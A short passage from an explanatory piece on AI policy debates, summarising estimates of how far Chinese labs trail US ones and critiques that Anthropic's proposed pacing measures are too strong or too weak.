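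Many people also expect China to overtake a slower United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. Limits on computing power or on AI's use in research would therefore shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Withholding finished models from the public would shrink it less, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to learn from. This would allow more time for testing, but the American models would keep improving in private at the same pace.

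Other critics think the measures are too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the safety standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate", and objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster by competing for the lead. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic treats its own measures as experiments that it may drop. Amodei concedes that voluntary restraint isn't enough, since one company that refuses could endanger everyone, and he wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.
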